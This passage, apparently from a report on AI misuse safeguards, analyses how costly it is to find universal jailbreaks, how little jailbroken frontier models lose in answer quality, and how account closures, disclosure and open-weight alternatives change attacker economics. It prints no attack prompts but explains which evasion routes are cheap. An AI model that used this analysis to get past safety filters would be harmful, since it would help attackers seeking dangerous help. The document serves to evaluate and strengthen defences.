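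More recent jailbreaks have not taken longer to develop. In 2026, AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for malicious cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that AISI found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. These cybersecurity results don't show that progress has stopped, because the 40-fold gain was in biology.

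Most real attackers would need longer than the testers of GPT-5.6 did. Unlike real attackers, the testers could read the exact wording of the policy and the monitor's reasoning, and they saw the filter's labels in real time. They were also specialists, and the hours they spent on one model don't include the years they spent learning the skills.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, has tried to express effort in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) split publicly known jailbreaks into 67 components, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts assembled. A combination counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five fields.

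| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The last figure, from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is a statistical lower bound because the researchers had no successes to average. All the costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so Timm and colleagues treat them as a relative measure of difficulty. When they calculated the costs in other ways, the dollar amounts changed but the order of the models did not, which gives some support for relying on the rankings.

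On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert combinations were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones, so an attacker who knew which components to use would hardly have to search.

The tests excluded every method that adjusts an attack in response to the target, so they measure how well a model resists a large stock of fixed attacks. Random search found no successful attack on GPT-5.6, at an estimated cost of more than $14,000, yet AISI's adaptive testers repeatedly succeeded within hours. The testers had more information, and OpenAI was still changing the safeguards between rounds, but the difference is a good reason not to treat $14,000 as the amount an adaptive attacker would have to spend.

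### What evasion does to the answer

An attacker can also pay in the quality of the answer. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to measure this without having to judge whether, say, instructions for a bomb would work. They trained or instructed models to refuse questions about mathematics or biology, whose right answers are known. They then jailbroke the models and counted the correct answers. The jailbreak tax is

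(accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

where "before" refers to the model without the added refusals and "after" covers only questions that the jailbroken model answered. If accuracy falls from 90% to 45%, the tax is 50%.

Eight kinds of jailbreak got past the refusals. The most damaging reduced accuracy in mathematics by 92%, while the least damaging had almost no effect. This proportional loss of accuracy, or tax, understates the damage on multiple-choice tests, because a model that has lost all its knowledge can still guess some answers correctly. With four options and a starting accuracy of 75%, pure guessing would give a tax of only 67%.

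If every method of evasion ruined the model's answers, a filter could protect people by forcing attackers to use one. This was a reasonable hope in early 2025, but the loss of accuracy has since become much smaller. Zhu, Wang and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions, mostly about biology, in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026). For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while the much more capable Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%.

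This is partly because many of these jailbreaks disguise both the question and the answer, and stronger models are better at working with disguised text. A disguise that greatly worsened one model's answers can therefore worsen its successor's only slightly. A designer who left disguised answers out of the training data because they used to be useless would now rank the attacker's options wrongly.

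Zhu and colleagues also tested the automated attack from *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* on three Claude models with Anthropic's filters. It got past the filter on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. With 25 requests, a difference of 8 percentage points is only two answers. The versions of the attack that evaded the filter best did no more damage than the others, at least to answer quality, whereas a spammer in the 2004 game had to give up more to lower the score further.

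Harder tasks may still be an exception. The loss was greater on questions that required more reasoning, and in a preliminary test on a longer task, several jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. However, on a benchmark of long cybersecurity tasks with the blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% with the best jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search and 83.6% without it. This result supports Zhu and colleagues' advice that developers not rely on a loss of quality when they argue that a model is safe.

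### The expected cost of a first success

Success rates, prices and account closures can be combined in a simple formula. Let s be the chance that a query succeeds, c the price of a query, d the chance that it costs the attacker an account, and b the cost of replacing the account. If each query is independent, the attacker needs 1/s queries on average, and each costs c + db. The expected cost of a first success is therefore

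(c + db) / s

If a query costs one cent and the attacker loses a $20 account every 1,000 queries, each query costs an average of three cents in total. In Anthropic's contests, the single prompt-response filter had one serious failure per 113,000 queries, so the attacker's expected cost per failure is about $3,390. The separate filters had one per 53,500, which gives about $1,600. The prices are invented, and the failure rates are illustrative because they rest on two and 13 failures.

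Some attackers will get lucky and succeed with much less than the average effort. Someone with $500 could afford about 16,700 queries and would have a 14% chance of beating the prompt-response filter. If 20 people each spent that much independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 95%. A filter can thus be too expensive for nearly every attacker to beat alone and still fail quickly when many try.

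Account closures matter more in this example than the filter's accuracy. Halving the success rate would double the expected cost of $3,390, while closing an account after every 20 queries would raise it to about $114,000. That increase depends on accounts being expensive to replace. If stolen accounts cost a dollar each, the expected cost under the same policy would be about $6,800.

The formula leaves out the attacker's time. Testers of Anthropic's final system made about 114 attempts an hour, and at that speed 113,000 queries would take roughly 990 hours. At an assumed $30 an hour, the labour would cost almost $30,000, about nine times as much as the queries and accounts. An automated attack removes most of this labour, so it could reduce the total cost far more than cheaper queries would.

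The result also depends on what counts as success. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an AI security company, puts the chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. At three cents per attempt, a success would cost about $2 with Astra and 50 cents with Neon. Some attempts take several messages, so the real costs would be higher, but not by a factor of a thousand. The contest rates are so much lower because they count methods that answered most of a set of difficult questions. Gray Swan also draws its attacks from public competitions, where other people have already done the work of finding them.

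### From effort to risk

A cost of $3,390 or seven hours of work doesn't by itself show whether a filter is good enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to convert effort into risk. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The one in this paper concerns novices, whom it defines as people with little expertise in the field and less than $30,000.

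The developer first pays a red team, people who attack the system with permission, to get answers to a set of harmful requests. The main result is E(r), the time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests. Closing the testers' accounts would interrupt their work, so the developer leaves them open and adds the time that a real attacker would lose by being banned. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account.

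If a novice with an unguarded model makes Q requests a day, then r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards, the novice reaches the same point only after r/Q + E(r) days. So the chance of causing harm after a given amount of work satisfies

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

The yearly risk is then

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D the damage from a successful one, and f(t) the distribution of how long people are willing to keep working. Subtracting the risk that would exist without the model gives the risk that the model adds.

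Suppose ten people a year attempt a task that takes 150 requests, and each makes five requests a day. Without safeguards they need 30 days, and 40% of them would work that long. If safeguards add 60 days, only 5% would work the full 90. Assume those who finish have a 10% chance of causing harm and the others have none. The safeguards then reduce the expected number of attempts that cause harm from 0.4 a year to 0.05, or from one every two and a half years to one every 20. These figures are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If 15% of people would work for 90 days, the interval falls from 20 years to less than seven.

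This sensitivity is the best argument against judging a filter by attacker effort. Red teams can measure E(r), but the number of attackers and their persistence come from expert judgement. A developer that wants to release a model could choose convenient values. Clymer and colleagues call their own model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but they think it is better than no model and recommend erring on the side of caution.

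The argument for including attacker effort is that standards without it don't work. A standard that allowed no jailbreaks would rule out every system AISI has tested. A standard based only on the share of harmful requests blocked would not distinguish a filter that fails at random from one with a single flaw that anyone can find and reuse. Even FAR.AI's minimal standard, which requires a model to withstand a fixed set of attacks and sets no minimum for attacker effort, accounts for effort indirectly because the attacks it covers are readily accessible.

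Developers use effort in this looser sense in their 2026 reports. OpenAI thinks any model probably has some universal jailbreaks, and it wants finding one to take "considerable time and effort". It used more than 700,000 hours of computing on high-end chips to search for them automatically. The best one it found succeeded on 10.0% of cybersecurity tasks with the safeguards running, and on none after OpenAI strengthened them. But OpenAI does not specify in its account of this testing how many hours or dollars would be enough, so a reader cannot tell what result would have delayed the release.

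Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks ranks attacker effort but doesn't estimate its cost. It gives a public technique the highest score for discoverability and gives zero to one that takes months of specialist work. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a similar rating that includes how easy a jailbreak is to deploy.

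Such scales help a company decide which known jailbreak to fix first. They don't estimate how many unknown jailbreaks remain or how soon somebody will find them, and a decision about release depends on both.

### Where effort protects least

An attacker who values one success at a million dollars will not mind paying $3,390. At three cents a query, the expected cost would exceed the gain only if the success rate were below one in 33 million. Such an attacker may still have a limited budget. Someone with $30,000 could afford a million queries, and the success rate would have to be below about one in 100 million to keep their chance of success below 1%. No contest so far could demonstrate a rate that low, because testers would have to send about 300 million queries without a success to establish it with 95% confidence, and the largest of Anthropic's four contests had 695,000.

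For attackers like this, effort matters mainly because it takes time and leaves traces. A million queries at the human testers' pace would take a year of round-the-clock work, and the provider might notice the pattern and report it to the police. But Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their kind of safety case is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm.

*When the finder of a method gives it away*, the average cost per user falls. If the search cost $3,390 and 1,000 people use the result, the average is $3.39 each. The relevant quantity is then how long the method works before the filter is fixed, and a static filter is never fixed. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, and in their example the risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level. A developer that responds within one month would be in time, provided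 the harm requires weeks of work with the model and the developer hears about the method. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them.

An attacker using an open-weight model has only the model's own refusals to overcome. Davies estimates that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Open-weight models also reduce what a filter on a closed model can achieve, because an attacker who gives up on one model can try another. If two models give equally useful answers and one costs $14,000 to break and the other $58, the attacker needs to spend only $58, and strengthening the filter on the first model would not change that. A filter's contribution therefore depends on how much better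 the filtered model's answers are than those available elsewhere.

How much rejecting prefills adds to an attacker's cost depends on the cheapest attack that remains. Suppose the cheapest attack with a prefill costs $50 to find and the cheapest without one costs $3,390. Disabling prefills multiplies the cost by about 68. But if an attack through the prompt costs $40, disabling prefills doesn't raise the cost for an attacker who knows about it. A provider could measure the difference by giving the same testers access with and without prefilling. FAR.AI's dollar figures can't be used to estimate it, because the toolkit changes the instructions, the earlier conversation and the user's messages, but not the opening of the model's current answer.
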